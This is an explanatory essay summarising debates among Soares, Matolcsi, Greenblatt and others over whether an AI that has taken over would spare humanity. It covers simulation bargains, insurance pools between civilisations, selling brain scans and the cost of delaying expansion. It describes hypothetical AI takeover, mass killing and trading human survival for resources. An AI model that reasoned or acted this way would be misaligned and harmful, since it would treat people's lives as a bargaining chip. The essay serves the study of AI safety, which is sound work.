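One reader of *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* accepted its case against an AI leaving humans a large share, but thought it had failed to rule out a share between a millionth and a trillionth. Paul Christiano made a related point in a comment on Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than anything the AI could gain by using Earth. An AI that cared even slightly about humans might therefore spare them without any decision-theoretic reason to do so. A pure paperclip maximiser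 has no such preference, so someone would have to offer it something in return for sparing them.

### Matolcsi's simulations

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests how humans could offer an AI something in return for sparing them. He traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Matolcsi proposes that if humans build an aligned superintelligence, they use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building one. In some of these simulations, an AI with alien goals would take over.

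The simulators then watch what the AI does. To earn the reward, it must stop other dangerous AIs, leave the people unharmed and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

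An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it thinks the chance that it is in one is r, then by sparing humans it gains ten planets with probability r and loses one planet with probability 1 − r. It should spare them if r is above 1/11.

The proposal could persuade even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). If the AI is in a simulation, sparing the people there would cause its simulators to reward it. A CDT agent that was unsure whether it was in a simulation would therefore have a reason to spare people, even if it didn't believe in any logical dependence between its choice and the simulators' choice.

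For an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible, however, the number of simulations matters only through the total payment. Much of the discussion assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and some branches have more weight than others. Suppose the branches where humans succeed have a billionth of the weight of those where they fail, and the successful humans run a trillion simulations. Weighted by branch, the simulated AIs then outnumber the real ones by a thousand to one. If humans pay ten planets per simulation, the total is ten trillion planets, which the lower weight of those branches makes worth 10,000 planets to the AI. The payment would be worth the same if humans predicted the AI's behaviour without simulating it and paid the whole amount at once.

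For an updateless AI, this is Nesov's trade with k equal to ten trillion. Matolcsi agrees, but would still run the simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons less ideally.

Soares doubts that an AI would care about being in a simulation, because it couldn't guess what its simulators wanted. They might reward it for making corkscrews, or for being good at pursuing its own goals. Matolcsi thinks the most obvious simulators are the successful descendants of people much like us, since they would have a clear reason to simulate this period of history.

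Another reader, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill them with young AIs that went on to pursue their goals undisturbed, which would make its earlier self confident that sparing humans would bring no reward. He expects humans to end up with a share in proportion to their chance of winning, however many simulations anyone runs. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the reward. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI with linear goals wouldn't give up that much for it, so he thinks the AI would struggle to offer more than they would.

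Future humans might also decide not to keep their side of the deal. Wei Dai argued that nothing people do now can bind them, just as a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books doesn't bind the adult. Once their own friends are safe, giving up ten planets to save one in another branch may look like a waste. Matolcsi now promises only that, if no serious objection turns up, he will argue for the scheme and put significant resources into it. This uncertainty makes the offer less valuable, but not worthless. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that humans will keep the deal, an offer of ten planets is worth as much to it as five certain ones.

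### The insurance pool

Other civilisations could also give an AI resources in exchange for sparing humans. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed an insurance pool in the discussion of Matolcsi's post. In his example, three planets each have a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and their inhabitants would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for sparing the people there. If the outcomes are independent, all three planets lose control only one time in eight, so everyone's risk of death falls from 50% to 12.5%.

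Soares restated Greenblatt's argument with numbers for a much larger pool:

1. Each civilisation that succeeds spends a millionth of its resources on rescuing members that failed.
2. Only one in a thousand succeeds, so the payment comes to about a billionth of a universe for each failure.
3. The AI keeps 99.9% of this to cover the distance, the transaction costs and the rival offers it has to turn down.
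4. It spends the remaining trillionth of its universe on the species it would otherwise have killed.

If the reachable universe contains 2⁷⁵ stars, a trillionth of it is nearly 40 billion stars. Greenblatt's own figures give a larger share. He supposes that naturally evolved species like ours end up with about 1% of all resources and spend a millionth of that on saving others, which is a hundred-millionth of the total.

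Soares set out the numbers to check that he understood the argument, but he doesn't accept its conclusion. He mainly questions whether enough members would succeed, whether the AI would get better offers, and whether aliens would trade for what humans actually want.

### If everyone fails together

The pool is useless if its members all fail for the same reason. On Greenblatt's three planets, perfectly correlated outcomes would leave everyone's risk at 50%. Soares thinks something close to this is likely, because the difficulty of aligning an AI is the same for everybody. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be 20% sure that the problem is easy, in which case nearly every branch succeeds, and 80% sure that it is too hard for a species like ours, in which case almost none does. The AI would be deciding in the second situation, where hardly anyone could compensate it.

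If humanity survived in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, the survivors would have to trade away everything they owned to secure one star for each of the other branches. Soares guesses that the proportion is even lower among branches that split from ours recently enough to contain the same people. Branches that split off generations ago include more survivors, but those survivors have less reason to care about us and far more doomed populations they could help instead.

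Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that if small random events made so little difference to the outcome, Soares's own work on AI safety would also make little difference, since random events partly determined whether he was born. Soares agreed that such events can change the outcome over decades, because they change who is alive, but he expects them to make very little difference over a few years. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in a thousand civilisations in a position like ours would succeed, which would be enough for the estimate above.

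Civilisations that succeed might also refuse to join. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour in his throat who wants to share the cost of health insurance with people who have never smoked. Greenblatt answers that everyone would have wanted the insurance before they knew how competent they were, and an updateless agent keeps to what it would have agreed to then. James Faville argued similarly in the same discussion that if humanity had a 15% chance of success under the successful civilisations' prior, those civilisations should use that figure, even if they could later calculate that the chance was almost zero.

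Soares distrusts any contract that becomes void if one party thinks about it too carefully. The parties giving something up would have to be updateless about the results of their own reasoning, which is the same open problem that arose when A tried to trade with an agent that never existed. Faville nevertheless estimated about a 30% chance that some trade of this sort would save a substantial part of humanity after an AI takeover, if nothing that took fewer resources did.

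### Whom to pay, and what else to buy

Survivors in other branches wouldn't know which AI had killed their counterparts. It might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something nobody has thought of. Soares first took this as a reason to expect that each AI would be offered too little to matter, but Matolcsi pointed out that the survivors could choose a goal at random. Suppose there are a thousand equally common goals, and the survivors in each branch give resources to an AI with one of them. Paperclip maximisers then receive resources in only a thousandth of the branches where humans survive, but they also control only a thousandth of the branches where humans don't, so the exchange rate stays the same.

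Soares then argued that the survivors' random choices would almost all be plausible civilisations that never existed, while a real AI could be confident that it was real. After Matolcsi offered a bet, the two discussed this in private, and Soares conceded that he was wrong. If the AI can't distinguish the simulated histories from real ones, it should take the deal. The survivors could also wait until real aliens nearby were about to launch a dangerous AI and use those aliens as their sample. Another reader later questioned the concession, and Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence about its own history might be very difficult in practice.

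Soares now thinks the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens. An AI could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case it ever met someone who would pay for them. This requires buyers, but no simulation or special decision theory. Some might buy because they had joined an insurance pool, and Soares has withdrawn his claim that there would be negligibly few of these. But others would buy for their own reasons, and might not treat the people they bought as those people would wish.

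The coalition offering the trade could also use its resources in other ways. If it simply wanted more happy civilisations, it could create them with fewer resources in universes where the AI is already aligned. It could also run its own simulations of doomed humans and give them somewhere to live, without giving a paperclip maximiser anything. The trade appeals mainly to people who care whether the inhabitants of the original Earth survive. Matolcsi says he wants it because part of him doesn't want his friends and their children killed.

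### The price of leaving Earth alone

Matolcsi's ten planets may be far too little, because the AI would lose more than Earth itself if it had to work around the people living there. The fastest way to expand might be to turn all of Earth into factories, and every delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a one-year delay loses three galaxies, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If rival aliens are expanding towards us, he thinks the loss could be as high as a hundred-millionth.

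The various estimates of what others would pay can be converted into the longest delay that each would cover.

| Payment, as a share of the universe | If a year costs a five-billionth | If a year costs a hundred-millionth |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred-millionth (Greenblatt's figures) | 50 years | 1 year |
| A billionth (the pool, before the AI takes its cut) | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| A trillionth (the pool, after the AI takes its cut) | 2 days | 53 minutes |

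In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well below a billionth of its long-run resources. A month's delay is too large a sacrifice in the last row of the table but acceptable in the other two, so the result depends heavily on how much the AI keeps for itself.

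A trillionth of the universe still contains 40 billion stars, which the AI could use later. It could kill everyone, expand at full speed, and then use some of those stars to house people restored from brain scans, much as Nesov imagined in 2009. Matolcsi would give two planets in return for that, compared with ten for leaving people physically alive. So on the lowest estimate, the argument gives more support to the AI restoring humanity later than to it letting humanity survive.

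Timing is another difficulty. Greenblatt points out that the AI would make most of its sacrifice during the takeover and just after it, when it might not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations would do. If its decision doesn't depend on theirs, and they know this, they have no reason to give it anything in return. Habryka added that a delay also gives rivals time to build a competing AI, which could make the first one lose everything. An AI might also kill a great many people to win. Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, though he calls it "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*.

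Levin replied to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that the outcome would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. He expects humans to fight back, so he thinks they are unlikely to die merely as a side effect of industrial growth. If he is right, an AI would have to consider the danger of leaving an active enemy alive as well as the delay.

### Common ground

Soares and his critics disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Greenblatt accepts that decision theory won't lead a paperclip maximiser to give humans a large part of the universe, and Soares accepts that someone might offer it something in exchange for preserving a few humans.

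Matolcsi says that keeping Earth and losing everything else would be a huge tragedy for anyone who wants to fill the universe with good lives. His scheme also doesn't create any new resources. For every planet an AI spares, somebody else gives up more than one. Habryka concludes that such trades can only multiply whatever success humans and others have already had at aligning AI, so if nobody had any chance of success, there would be nothing to trade with.
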